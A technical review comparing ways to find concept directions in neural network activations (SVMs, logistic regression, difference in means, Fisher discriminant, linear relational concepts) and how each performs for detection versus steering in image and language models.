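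The usual theoretical guarantee for SVMs doesn't help much here. Cortes and Vapnik show that, for separable data, the expected error rate on new examples is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples. This ratio was as low as 3% in one of their real problems, even in a space with a billion dimensions. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained SVMs on ResNet-50 activations to separate 50 concept pictures from 50 random ones, and on average 77% of the concept pictures and 98% of the random ones were support vectors. With those shares, the bound on the error rate is about 88%, while random guessing would give 50%.

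### Logistic regression as a slow SVM

Many probes use logistic regression instead of an SVM. It replaces the hinge loss with

loss = log(1 + exp(−y (w · a + b)))

This loss never reaches zero. When the examples are separable and nothing penalises long weights, making w longer always reduces the loss a little more, so the best w is infinitely long. Its direction can still settle down. Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, tends to the direction of the widest-margin SVM. (The proof treats the intercept as an appended 1, so the limit has the penalty on b² described above.)

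This happens because, once w is long, an example's contribution to each update shrinks roughly as exp(−score). If the nearest examples score 10 and the others score 20 or more, each of the nearest contributes at least 22,000 times as much as any of the others. The updates therefore come almost entirely from the examples that would be support vectors, and w gradually becomes a weighted sum of them.

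Gradient descent moves a logistic probe toward the SVM direction very slowly. The distance between the two directions typically shrinks in proportion to 1/log t after t steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it. A probe that stops after a few hundred steps may still be far from the SVM direction, even with perfect training accuracy. Held-out loss is a poor guide to when to stop, because each remaining mistake adds more to the loss as the weights grow. When Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier, its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 between epochs 50 and 4,000, while its validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%.

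The result also depends on the optimiser. In a two-dimensional test, Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, separated the data but had not reached the SVM direction after two million passes. In ResNet-50, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that plain stochastic gradient descent (which estimates each step from a few examples) gave weights clustered around zero, while Adam tended to give weights whose distribution had two separate peaks. With an ordinary penalty on ‖w‖, the logistic direction approaches the SVM's only as the penalty's strength approaches zero.

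### How far the settings move the direction

"SVM baseline" can refer to many different directions, because the direction depends on C, the intercept, the class balance, and several other choices that papers often leave out.

The SVM direction depends on the scale of each entry. With one French example at (1, 1) and one foreign example at (0, 0), the direction weights both entries equally. If the second entry were ten times larger, the French example would be at (1, 10) and the direction would be (0.10, 0.995). The SVM relies more on the enlarged entry because it keeps w short, and a given weight on a larger entry separates the examples further. Unpenalised logistic regression on overlapping classes instead gives an enlarged entry a smaller share of the direction. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, prove that if an entry becomes 1,000 times larger, its best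 weight becomes 1,000 times smaller.

Pahde and colleagues also tested scaling on real activations. They inserted a timestamp into pictures of skin lesions, or brightened X-rays of hands, and recorded how an image classifier's activations changed. This gave them a known direction for comparison. Rescaling the entries before training brought the directions from SVMs and other linear classifiers closer to the known one. They say researchers often overlook this step.

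In the same study, the classifiers' directions also moved away from the known direction as the number of timestamped pictures fell, and they quickly got worse when some of the labels were wrong. In Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' experiments, synthetic images designed to match the "dog" direction showed more eyes and snouts as the training set grew, so more data changed what the direction represented as well as making it more accurate.

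The random seed may determine which negatives go into the training set, or the random choices made by the solver, the program that searches for the best w. For fixed data and settings, the SVM objective has exactly one best w, so the solver's seed affects the result only if the solver stops before reaching it, as fast solvers based on stochastic gradient descent often do.

Schmalwasser and colleagues measured the combined effect. For each concept, they kept the same 60 positive pictures, drew 30 different sets of 60 random negatives, and trained a new classifier on each set. They then computed the average cosine between the resulting directions. They also tried logistic regression and ridge classification, which fits the labels by least squares with a penalty on ‖w‖². These are the results for four of the eight image networks in that comparison:

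| Network | SVM accuracy | Cosine between SVM refits | Cosine between logistic refits | Cosine between ridge refits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-XXL | 95% | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50 | 87% | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| EVA-02-L/14 | 90% | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| RegNetY | 98% | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The SVMs for RegNetY were almost perfect on held-out pictures, yet a typical pair of their directions was about 83 degrees apart, a cosine of about 0.12. Random directions in a space with a million dimensions have cosines of around 0.001, so the SVM directions were much closer than chance, but still much too far apart to count as a single "SVM direction" for each concept.

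The experiment doesn't separate the effect of new negatives from the randomness of the solver. The SVMs used stochastic gradient descent. The other two methods gave steadier results, which suggests that the solver causes much of the variation, although those methods also minimise different losses. An exact solver and a fixed set of negatives would probably give a more repeatable baseline. Without them, a cosine of 0.4 between a new method's direction and an SVM's is hard to interpret as a disagreement between the methods, because two SVMs for the same concept in ResNet-50 disagree by just as much.

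## Why the two directions differ, and what each is good for

An SVM direction and an average differ partly because of settings, solvers and the choice of negatives. They also differ systematically, because SVM training favours directions along which examples of the same class vary little, while averaging ignores this variation. To isolate that effect, we can compare the SVM with the difference in means, since the offset common to all activations distorts neither.

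### When the two agree

Suppose the activations of French and foreign cities form two round clouds of the same size. Within each class, every direction then has the same variance and no two entries are correlated, which statisticians call a spherical covariance. If the clouds are also Gaussian, with means μ₁ and μ₀ and variance σ², we can compute how much likelier an activation a is to come from the French cloud than from the foreign one. The log of that ratio is

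(‖a − μ₀‖² − ‖a − μ₁‖²) / 2σ² = (μ₁ − μ₀) · a / σ² + constant

The ‖a‖² terms cancel, so the ratio depends on a only through its dot product with the difference in means. No other score ranks the cities better, so the difference in means is the best direction for detection.

An SVM sees only a sample from the clouds, but it can arrive at the same direction. Independent random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles and have nearly equal lengths. So take n examples, half of them French, subtract their overall mean, and suppose that each then has length L and is at right angles to the others. The SVM's weights are a weighted sum of examples, w = Σ αᵢ y⁽ⁱ⁾ a⁽ⁱ⁾. Because of the right angles, only an example's own term affects its score:

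w · a⁽ⁱ⁾ = αᵢ y⁽ⁱ⁾ L²

With balanced classes the best intercept is zero, and the shortest w that meets every condition gives each example a score of exactly +1 or −1. Every αᵢ is then 1/L², and

w = (1/L²) Σ y⁽ⁱ⁾ a⁽ⁱ⁾ = (n/2L²) × (mean(with) − mean(without))

All the examples are support vectors with equal weight, which makes the SVM an average. (Centred examples add up to zero, so they can't be exactly at right angles, but the result still holds if every pair has the same slightly negative dot product.)

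Schmalwasser and colleagues' FastCAV method relies on this similarity. It is mean-centring with the concept and random pictures together as the broad set, so it gives the same direction as the difference in means. The researchers show that it matches the Fisher discriminant, a classical classifier, if both sets are Gaussian, equally large and have spherical covariance. To connect this to the SVM, they cite Shashua's 1999 result that an SVM's direction is the Fisher discriminant of its support vectors alone. In high-dimensional spaces most examples are support vectors, so leaving out the others should change little. The researchers describe these assumptions as strong.

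The two directions are close but not identical. Across seven image networks, the average cosine between FastCAV's direction and the SVM's was 0.81 to 0.90, and their accuracies were within three percentage points of each other. In ResNet-50, the cosine between them was 0.84, while two SVMs trained with different random negatives had a cosine of only 0.40. Replacing the SVM with an average therefore changed the direction less than retraining the SVM with different negatives did. Two FastCAV directions computed with different random negatives had a cosine of 0.82.

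### Within-class covariance and the Fisher discriminant

Real activations within a class usually spread more in some directions than in others. The within-class covariance matrix, Σ_W, describes this spread. To compute its entry in row j and column k, we multiply each example's deviations from its own class mean in activation entries j and k, then average the products over all examples. The diagonal holds the variances, and the other entries show which parts of the activation rise and fall together.

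Write Δ for the difference in means. Along a direction w, the two classes' mean scores are w · Δ apart, and the scores within each class have variance w · Σ_W w. The Fisher discriminant is the direction that maximises the squared gap relative to that variance:

(w · Δ)² / (w · Σ_W w)

The solution is w = Σ_W⁻¹ Δ, the inverse of the within-class covariance times the difference in means. One way to derive it is to stretch and squeeze the space until the clouds are round, by multiplying every activation by Σ_W^(−1/2). In the new coordinates, the best direction is the difference in means, Σ_W^(−1/2) Δ. Its dot product with a transformed activation is

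(Σ_W^(−1/2) Δ) · (Σ_W^(−1/2) a) = (Σ_W⁻¹ Δ) · a

If the clouds are already round, the inverse covariance only changes the length of Δ. If the variances differ, it changes the relative weights of the entries. In the earlier example, two entries are each 1 higher for French cities and have standard deviations of 0.1 and 10, so the discriminant gives the first 10,000 times the weight of the second.

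The two directions can differ even when the variances are equal, if the entries are correlated. Suppose French cities average 1 higher than other cities on the first entry and the same on the second, so Δ = (1, 0). Within each class, both entries have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. This could happen if the second entry rises with a city's fame, and the first rises with both fame and being French. Multiplying Δ by the inverse covariance gives a vector along (1, −0.9), which is 42 degrees from Δ.

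The second entry doesn't distinguish the classes on its own, but it helps to remove the effect of fame from the first. For a famous foreign city at (1.8, 2) and an obscure French one at (0.1, −1), the difference in means gives scores of 1.8 and 0.1, which wrongly ranks the foreign city higher. The discriminant gives scores of 0 and 1, which is the correct order.

The same thing happens across the whole population. Along either vector, the gap between the mean scores is 1. Along Δ the variance is also 1, but along (1, −0.9) it is

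1 + 0.81 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19

which is a standard deviation of 0.44. For Gaussian classes, the AUROC is Φ(gap / (√2 × standard deviation)), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. It rises from 0.76 to 0.95.

The discriminant is a poor choice for steering here. If we use it to raise the first entry by 1, we also lower the second by 0.9, so the activation resembles that of a much more obscure city. Starting from the average foreign city at (0, 0), we end up at (1, −0.9). French cities with a first entry of 1 have an average second entry of 0, with a standard deviation of 0.44, so this point is about two standard deviations from their average. Adding Δ instead moves the whole foreign cloud exactly onto the French one.

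### Where the SVM falls

With many overlapping examples, an SVM behaves like Fisher's discriminant. The hinge loss is convex, so for fixed mean scores, a wider spread raises the average loss. Training therefore favours a small variance for a given gap between the class means, which is also Fisher's criterion. Pahde and colleagues use this argument to prove that correlated noise makes logistic regression's direction deviate from the concept's, and they prove a similar result for the SVM's margin.

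The SVM also penalises the length of w. For a large sample of Gaussian classes with the same covariance, setting the derivative of its objective to zero gives a direction of the form

w ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δ

where I is the identity matrix and λ depends on C. A small C means a large λ, which makes the λI term dominate and brings w close to the difference in means. A large C means a small λ and a direction close to the discriminant. This table follows the path in the two-entry example:

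| λ | Direction | Angle from Δ | AUROC | Change in second entry when the first rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.90) | 42° | 0.95 | −0.90 |
| 1 | (1, −0.45) | 24° | 0.87 | −0.45 |
| 10 | (1, −0.08) | 5° | 0.78 | −0.08 |
| Very large | (1, 0) | 0° | 0.76 | 0 |

When there are fewer examples than dimensions, Σ_W has no inverse, because the sample has no variation in many directions. As λ approaches zero, the direction of w then approaches that of the part of Δ at right angles to every difference between examples of the same class. A hard-margin SVM gives the same direction if all its examples are support vectors, because every example in one class must then score exactly +1 and every example in the other exactly −1, which puts w at right angles to all differences within a class.

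Such a direction can fit accidents of the sample, and using a covariance estimated from few examples can make it less accurate. When Schmalwasser and colleagues tried the full Fisher discriminant, it was 72% accurate in ResNet-50, where the difference in means reached 89%. In RegNetY the figures were 63% and 97%. The discriminant was more accurate in one vision transformer, ViT-B/16, by 89% to 83%. It is the best linear detector when the covariance is known, but with 60 pictures per class and hundreds of thousands of entries, the covariance is far from known.

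### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists had the same problem with classifiers trained on brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two channels. The first picks up the brain signal plus the heartbeat, and the second picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the brain signal perfectly, so the best weights are (1, −1). Anyone who read these weights as a map of the brain would wrongly conclude that the signal was equally strong in both channels.

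They call the two vectors a filter and a pattern. A filter is a set of weights that extracts a signal from the measurements, here (1, −1). A pattern lists how strongly the signal shows up in each channel, here (1, 0). The choice between them depends on the purpose. A brain-computer interface for a paralysed patient needs the filter, because it only has to read the patient's intention accurately, whereas a surgeon deciding where to cut needs the pattern.

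A filter's weights can even be largest where the signal is absent. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes differ only in the first channel, but the Fisher discriminant is (1, 2), which gives the second channel twice the weight. The second channel alone has a correlation of only 0.04 with the class label, but adding it with this weight raises the correlation from 0.83, for the first channel alone, to 0.92.

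To convert a filter into a pattern, we multiply it by the covariance of all the activations, ignoring their labels. Each entry of the result is the covariance between that entry of the activation and the filter's score. For the Fisher discriminant, the result is the difference in means. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, give the formula. If π is the share of examples with the concept, the overall covariance is Σ_W + π(1 − π) Δ Δᵀ, and multiplying it by Σ_W⁻¹ Δ gives

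(1 + π(1 − π) Δ · Σ_W⁻¹ Δ) × Δ

The bracket is a number, so the result points along Δ. In the two-entry example, Σ_W times (1, −0.9) is (0.19, 0), which is the pattern we started with. The conversion also works on SVM weights, and *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies it to them, but the result need not be exactly the difference in means.

Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, make the same distinction for vision networks, between a "decoding direction" that reads a concept and an "encoding direction" that writes it. They point out that researchers often use the decoding direction where the encoding direction would fit better. For example, the sensitivity test of Kim and colleagues takes its small step along a classifier's weights. Suppose the later layers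 of the network in our example respond only to fame, the second entry. A step along Δ correctly leaves the output unchanged, because being French has no effect on it. A step along (1, −0.9) lowers the output, so the test would wrongly indicate that being French lowers it.

The confounds described earlier can still skew the difference in means. If the French cities in the sample were also more famous, and so averaged 1 higher on the second entry, Δ would become (1.9, 1), which is 28 degrees from the direction we want. Converting the discriminant into a pattern would give the same skewed vector.

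### Pictures with a known direction

In most networks, nobody knows a concept's true direction, so we can't check which baseline is closer to it. Pahde and colleagues addressed this by adding concepts to pictures. They put a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma pictures in a skin-lesion dataset and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group, so that networks trained on the data would learn these features as shortcuts. Their third dataset contained computer-drawn birds in ten classes. Each class was defined by a single part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape, and all other parts were random.

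For each picture, the researchers defined the true direction as the activation with the concept minus the activation without it. They then measured its cosine with the difference in means and with the weights of several classifiers. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an image classifier, and on all three datasets, the difference in means was closer to the true direction than the SVM's weights were. The SVM was better at separating pictures with the concept from those without it. Other networks showed the same trend. In a further test with the timestamps, they searched for directions without using labels. The best one was closer to the true direction than the SVM's but not as close as the difference in means.

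The alignment test favours the difference in means by design, because averaging the true directions over many pictures gives a mean of paired differences, which is itself a difference in means. If the researchers had defined the true direction as the one that detects the concept most accurately, the SVM would have scored higher. The results of using the directions are stronger evidence.

One use was the sensitivity test, which should find that each bird class's defining part matters, because a network can recognise the class only by that part. With the difference in means, the scores in VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0 were as far as possible from the neutral value of 0.5. With classifier weights they were closer to 0.5, although most of the classifiers were over 90% accurate on unseen pictures. For a wing concept in VGG16, noise from other parts of the picture outweighed the wing and turned the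 result negative. In ResNet-18 all the methods got a perfect score, apparently because its sensitivity to a concept was spread over the whole picture.

The other use was to make a network unlearn a shortcut. The researchers retrained each network with a penalty on its sensitivity to the concept direction. They then tested it on pictures that all had the timestamp, where a network that still relied on the timestamp would do badly.

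| Network | No correction | SVM direction | Logistic regression direction | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 28% | 36% | 37% | 69% |
| ResNet-50 | 51% | 68% | 69% | 71% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55% | 65% | 67% | 72% |
| Vision transformer | 67% | 61% | 72% | 73% |

Accuracy on clean pictures changed by at most two percentage points. The difference in means performed best every time, but its lead was large only in VGG16, and logistic regression was within two points of it in two of the networks. For real sticking plasters in the skin pictures, the choice of direction made almost no difference, probably because the plasters had caused few errors in most of the networks to begin with.

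Pahde and colleagues recommend the difference in means for some uses, but they say classifier weights may be better for interpretable models that first score each picture on a list of concepts and then predict its class from the scores. Their reason is that these models need accurate scores, and it matters less where the vectors point.

### Between the discriminant and the difference in means

Language models have shown a similar split. Sadeghi and Becker report that Li and colleagues (2023) and Marks and Tegmark (2024) found that the difference in means can steer a model better than the direction from a trained probe. Such comparisons test only two directions, usually at a chosen steering strength, so they can't show whether a direction between them would work better. One direction may also steer better simply because a push of the same size along it disturbs the model more.

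Sadeghi and Becker instead tested a range of directions, using the formula (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δ. They expressed λ as a multiple of τ, the average within-class variance per entry, because the scale of activations varies greatly between models. They tried 13 values of λ from 0.001τ to 1,000τ, and also tested the difference in means itself. They ran the tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it, using a layer a little before the middle of each model.

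For truthfulness, the researchers used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, with 5,882 answers labelled true or false. For sentiment, they used 2,000 Yelp reviews. They estimated the directions on about half of each dataset and tested them on the rest. In the truthfulness test, they measured the steering effect as the increase in the true answer's log-probability relative to that of the most likely false answer. In the sentiment test, they gave the model the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was" and measured the change in the log-odds of eight positive words, such as "great", against eight negative ones.

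To make the comparison fair, they compared the directions at steering strengths that produced equal side effects. They measured the side effect by steering the model on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia and calculating how far its predictions for the next word moved, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if nothing changes. They matched all directions to the small divergence produced by adding a difference-in-means vector one tenth as long as the activation, or one hundredth as long in Gemma, where activations are far longer.

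Detection was best near λ = τ in all six combinations of model and concept, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. Steering was strongest at much larger λ, between 10τ and 316τ. The table gives steering effects relative to the difference in means, so 1 means equally strong. The "best" direction is the one that steered best on one half of the test data, and its score comes from the other half.

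| Concept | Model | Best AUROC | Steering at λ = τ | Steering at best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.960 | 0.21 | 1.01 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.961 | 0.25 | 1.10 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.968 | 0.64 | 1.07 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.981 | 0.76 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.966 | 0.79 | 1.56 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.978 | 1.00 | 1.27 |

For truthfulness, the direction that detects best steers weakly, and no direction beats the difference in means by the 10% margin the researchers had set in advance (the gain on Qwen was 9.6%). Geometry explains much of this if the model's behaviour responds only to the part of a push that lies along Δ. The directions at the detection end have cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with Δ. With the side effect held fixed, one can push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard along them, which doesn't make up for their smaller component along Δ. The steering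 curves predicted this way had correlations of 0.91 to 1.00 with the measured ones.

For sentiment, by contrast, the best detector steered about as well as the difference in means, at 0.99 to 1.11 times its effect, and a direction between the two did 27% to 56% better. The best detector was at 3τ in Llama and Qwen, so the table's λ = τ column understates its effect. In Llama and Qwen, the gain was larger than the geometric prediction, so some of the push at right angles to Δ must also have affected sentiment.

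### What the matched texts changed

The sentiment result had a possible flaw because the researchers estimated the directions from the first 120 words of each review but steered on prompts made of the first 24 words and the closing phrase. For truthfulness, the steering prompt began with an instruction that the labelled texts lacked. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment, using the same kind of text to estimate the directions and to steer.

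| Concept | Model | At λ = τ: original texts | At λ = τ: matched texts | At best λ: original texts | At best λ: matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
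| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

With matched texts, the sentiment results look much more like the truthfulness results. The advantage of an intermediate direction disappears in Llama and Gemma and shrinks in Qwen. For truthfulness in Gemma, however, the direction at λ = τ now steers better than the difference in means, mainly because the effect of the difference in means fell from 0.56 to 0.19 without the instruction. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best region for steering was still closer to the difference in means than the best region for detection was.

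That shift between the two regions is the most robust finding. It appeared in 59 of 60 cases when the researchers repeated the test at ten layers, although in four of those cases the best regions for detection and steering partly overlapped. The exception was an early layer of Llama, where the difference in means didn't steer towards truthfulness at all. The shift also appeared with budgets from a quarter to four times the original. The exact location of the best steering direction is less settled, since it varied with the concept, the layer, the texts, and whether the researchers added the direction to activations or rotated activations towards it.

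A good detector is sometimes also a usable steering vector. A third concept, "unknown", means that none of the model's sampled answers to a question was correct. Its best detector steered uncertain wrong answers towards "I don't know" 73% to 100% as strongly as the difference in means did. The gap in steering strength therefore has to be measured for each concept.

Sadeghi and Becker list several other limits. They tested truthfulness on only one dataset, the same one they used to estimate the directions. A larger margin for the true answer doesn't necessarily change which answer the model gives. They measured the side effect only on the next word of neutral text, so two directions with equal side effects there might disrupt an actual answer by different amounts. They also computed the directions from a formula and trained no SVMs. The large-sample argument above implies that an SVM lies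 on the same path, but real activations are not exactly Gaussian, and an SVM trained on a few hundred examples could be some distance from that path.

### Moving directions between models, and other evidence

The difference between reading and writing a concept also matters when researchers transfer a direction from one model to another. Sadeghi and Becker used neutral text to fit a linear map from one model's activations to another's, and a second map in reverse. A steering vector is a displacement, so it goes through the forward map. A probe turns an activation into a score, so it goes through the transpose of the reverse map. For truthfulness and sentiment, transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the receiving model's own probe. Transferred differences in means kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect, and did worse than the probe in 11 of 12 comparisons. Some of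 that loss may come from the maps, which fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text. The 12 comparisons involve only three models.

*Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) reports an even wider gap between detection and steering in a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B. It uses directions to discourage the model from using tools on maths problems. A linear probe separated the two kinds of activation perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. But steering with the probe's direction gave an average tool use of 1.235, while steering with the difference in means gave 0.235. Dividing each entry of the difference in means by its spread didn't help. All the vectors had the same length, but the comparison didn't match their side effects, so part of the gap could reflect how strongly each one disturbed the model overall.

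Detection accuracy is still useful to someone who wants to steer, as long as they measure it along the steering vector. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 datasets of assistant behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, where some behaviours respond to steering much more reliably than others. The better the difference in means separated the positive examples from the negative ones, the more reliably it steered. This is compatible with Sadeghi and Becker's result, because Braun compared different behaviours, while they compared different directions for one behaviour. Poor separation along the difference in means suggests that steering may fail, but switching to a direction with a higher AUROC won't necessarily make steering work.

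## Linear relational concepts against both baselines

Chanin and colleagues compared a new kind of concept direction with two baselines, input averaging and a linear SVM. Their study first appeared in 2023 and used GPT-J and Llama2-7B, both long since superseded, so its scores are now mainly of historical interest, but its design is still instructive. The new method did better, but the size of its lead, and in one case whether it led or trailed, depends on choices that have little to do with the quality of the directions.

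### From a relation to a direction

The new method gets its direction from the model's own computation. Take the prompt "Paris is located in the country of". A middle layer computes an activation s for the last token of the subject, "Paris". A later layer computes an activation o, from which the model produces the object, "France". The layers in between are far from linear, but for a single relation, such as "located in country", one matrix W and one vector b may be a good enough approximation for every subject:

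o ≈ W s + b

The idea of treating relations as matrices is older than today's language models. Paccanaro and Hinton (2000), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, trained a vector for each concept and a matrix for each relation, so that multiplying the two gave roughly the vector of the related concept. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, showed that language models already behave this way for some relations, and that W can be calculated without training anything. They used the Jacobian, a table of derivatives. Its entry in row j and column k is the rate at which entry j of o changes when entry k of s changes slightly. If prompt i has activations sᵢ and oᵢ and Jacobian Jᵢ, then

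W = mean of Jᵢ

b = mean of (oᵢ − Jᵢ sᵢ)

Hernandez and colleagues averaged over eight prompts per relation and called the result a linear relational embedding. In GPT-J, it reproduced the model's next token for more than 60% of subjects in almost half of the 47 relations they tested. For companies and their chief executives, no linear method they tried exceeded 6%, although GPT-J itself predicted the right person for 69 companies.

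Chanin and colleagues ran this map backwards. They took the object activations for "France", worked out which subject activation would have produced them, and used that as the France direction:

v = mean of W†(o − b), scaled to length 1

Chanin and colleagues called v a linear relational concept. W† is a low-rank inverse of W. Any matrix can be broken down into input directions, each with its own gain, and an ordinary inverse divides by every gain, including the tiny ones. Suppose W multiplies the first entry by 2 and the second by 0.01, and o − b is (4, 0.1), where the 0.1 is noise. The ordinary inverse gives (2, 10), which is mostly noise. A rank-1 inverse keeps only the larger gain and gives (2, 0). In Llama2-7B, they kept the 192 largest of 4,096 gains. Performance peaked at a rank of about 200 and was much worse at full rank.

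Chanin and colleagues also changed the relational embedding in two ways. Hernandez and colleagues had taken o from the last layer, while Chanin and colleagues used an earlier one, layer 21 in Llama2-7B. They also averaged over all the answer's tokens, because Hernandez and colleagues had used only the first, which doesn't distinguish "Bill Gates" from "Bill of Rights".

### How close this is to an average

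The formula looks very different from input averaging, but a little algebra brings them together. Suppose the linear approximation were exact, so that o = W s + b for every city. Then

W†(o − b) = W†W s = P s

where P keeps the part of s that lies along the 192 input directions with the largest gains and deletes the rest. Averaging over French cities gives P times the input average. In this ideal case, the method is input averaging followed by a filter, which removes whatever has little effect on the answer.

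The approximation isn't exact, so the object activations also matter. If the Jacobian varies little between prompts, b is close to ō − W s̄, where ō and s̄ are the means over the prompts used to fit W. Before scaling, the France direction is then

v ≈ W†(mean o for France − ō) + P s̄

The first term subtracts the average object activation from France's, which is a form of centring. The second term is the same for every country. Plain input averaging subtracts nothing, so it has no counterpart to the first term.

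This may explain a result that Chanin and colleagues found puzzling. They fitted W and b on a single prompt, and accuracy was 69% if that prompt concerned a different object from the concept, but only 31% if it concerned the same one. Steering showed the same pattern, with success rates of 70% and 31%. They suspected that a different object has some regularising effect. With a single fitting prompt (s₀, o₀), the formula becomes

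v = W†(mean o for France − o₀) + P s₀

If the fitting prompt is about Tokyo, the first term is a contrast between France and Japan. If it is about Lyon, the first term contrasts France with France and nearly vanishes. The term is exactly zero when Lyon is the only French city in the training set, and many objects in the dataset had just one training example. That leaves a filtered version of one city's activation. If this explanation is right, the filter would not have been enough without the contrast between objects.

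### The benchmark and its results

The data came from Hernandez and colleagues' 47 relations, which cover facts, common sense, linguistic knowledge and social biases. Chanin and colleagues dropped one-to-one relations such as "capital city of country", because each concept in them has only one example, which leaves none for testing. That left 39 relations with 10,671 examples. They also dropped every example the model answered wrongly, and any relation with fewer than five test examples.

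The experiments used five random splits, each dividing a relation's examples into equal training and test sets with at least one training example per object. Each training prompt began with four solved examples of the same relation, while the test prompts had no solved examples and used different wording. The subject activations came from layer 17 in Llama2-7B and layer 14 in GPT-J, and the object activations came from layers 21 and 20, respectively. The preprint lists five prompts for fitting each relational embedding, while the published version lists 20 for the main benchmark, though the scores are identical.

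The researchers scored accuracy and causality (the success rate of steering edits) as described earlier. In symbols, each edit changed the subject's activation h at every layer l by

β ‖h⁽ˡ⁾‖ (v_new − v_old)

with β set to 0.075 for Llama2-7B and 0.05 for GPT-J. Both vectors came from the one subject layer, but the edit used them at all layers. They made the edit everywhere because later tokens can otherwise still read the original subject from layers before the edit. When objects had several tokens, they judged success by the least probable token of each.

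| Method | Llama2-7B accuracy | Llama2-7B causality | GPT-J accuracy | GPT-J causality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear relational concept | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Same, with final object layer and first token only | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Linear SVM without intercept | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Input averaging | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The standard deviations across the five splits were between 0.01 and 0.03. The upper bound on accuracy is 1.00, because the model answered every remaining prompt correctly. The lower bound is less clear, because the study gives no score for guessing and the number of possible answers varies by relation. Some relations have dozens, while others, such as the gender usually associated with a name, have very few.

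The second row of the table shows results without either change to the relational embedding. On Llama2-7B, accuracy falls to 0.74, against 0.73 for the SVM. The inverted Jacobian alone therefore gave almost no advantage in detection on that model, and the method also needed a well-chosen object layer and all of the answer's tokens. Using all the tokens matters more for Llama2-7B, where 28% of the test examples had multi-token objects, than for GPT-J, where about 2% did. The researchers plotted accuracy for every object layer from 18 to 31 on the same benchmark and describe no separate validation set, so part of layer 21's advantage may come from choosing it after seeing the results. They mention no comparable search for the SVM, such as over C.

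The two changes did not improve steering. Using the final layer and first token instead gave the same causality score on Llama2-7B and a slightly higher one on GPT-J.

### Averaging over relations or pooling examples

Each score in the table is an average of the accuracies on individual relations. Chanin and colleagues gave every relation equal weight so that the largest ones wouldn't dominate. They could instead have pooled all the test examples and computed the share that each method got right.

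Averaging accuracy over relations and pooling all test examples can give quite different results. Suppose one relation has 900 test examples, on which a new method is 82% accurate and the SVM 80%. Another has 10 examples, on which they are 90% and 70% accurate. The new method leads by 86% to 75% when accuracy is averaged over relations, but by only 82.1% to 79.9% when the examples are pooled. The 11-point lead comes almost entirely from two examples in the small relation.

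The real dataset is nearly as lopsided. Its 21 factual relations contain 89% of the examples but make up only 54% of the relations. Chanin and colleagues published pooled scores for each split in an appendix, as part of a significance test, which makes it possible to compare the leads over the SVM in percentage points:

| Measure | Averaged over relations | Pooled, mean of five splits | Pooled, range over splits |
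|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B accuracy | 8 | 3.3 | 2.2 to 4.1 |
| GPT-J accuracy | 6 | 0.5 | −3.2 to 3.2 |
| Llama2-7B causality | 9 | 11.9 | 9.6 to 15.7 |
| GPT-J causality | 8 | 14.8 | 13.1 to 16.5 |

Pooling the examples more than halves the new method's accuracy lead over the SVM on Llama2-7B and nearly eliminates it on GPT-J, while the steering leads grow. On Llama2-7B, the SVM's accuracy rises from 73% to about 81%, but the new method's rises only from 81% to 84%. The SVM evidently does better on the large relations, as one would expect of a classifier that has to find a boundary in 4,096 dimensions, sometimes with a single positive example.

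The average over relations is more relevant to someone who wants directions for many concepts with few examples each, and the new method did well by that measure. For someone with hundreds of examples per relation, the pooled figures are more relevant, and there the SVM was nearly as good. The average over relations is noisier, though, because one changed answer in a relation with five test examples moves that relation's accuracy by 20 points and the overall average by about half a point.

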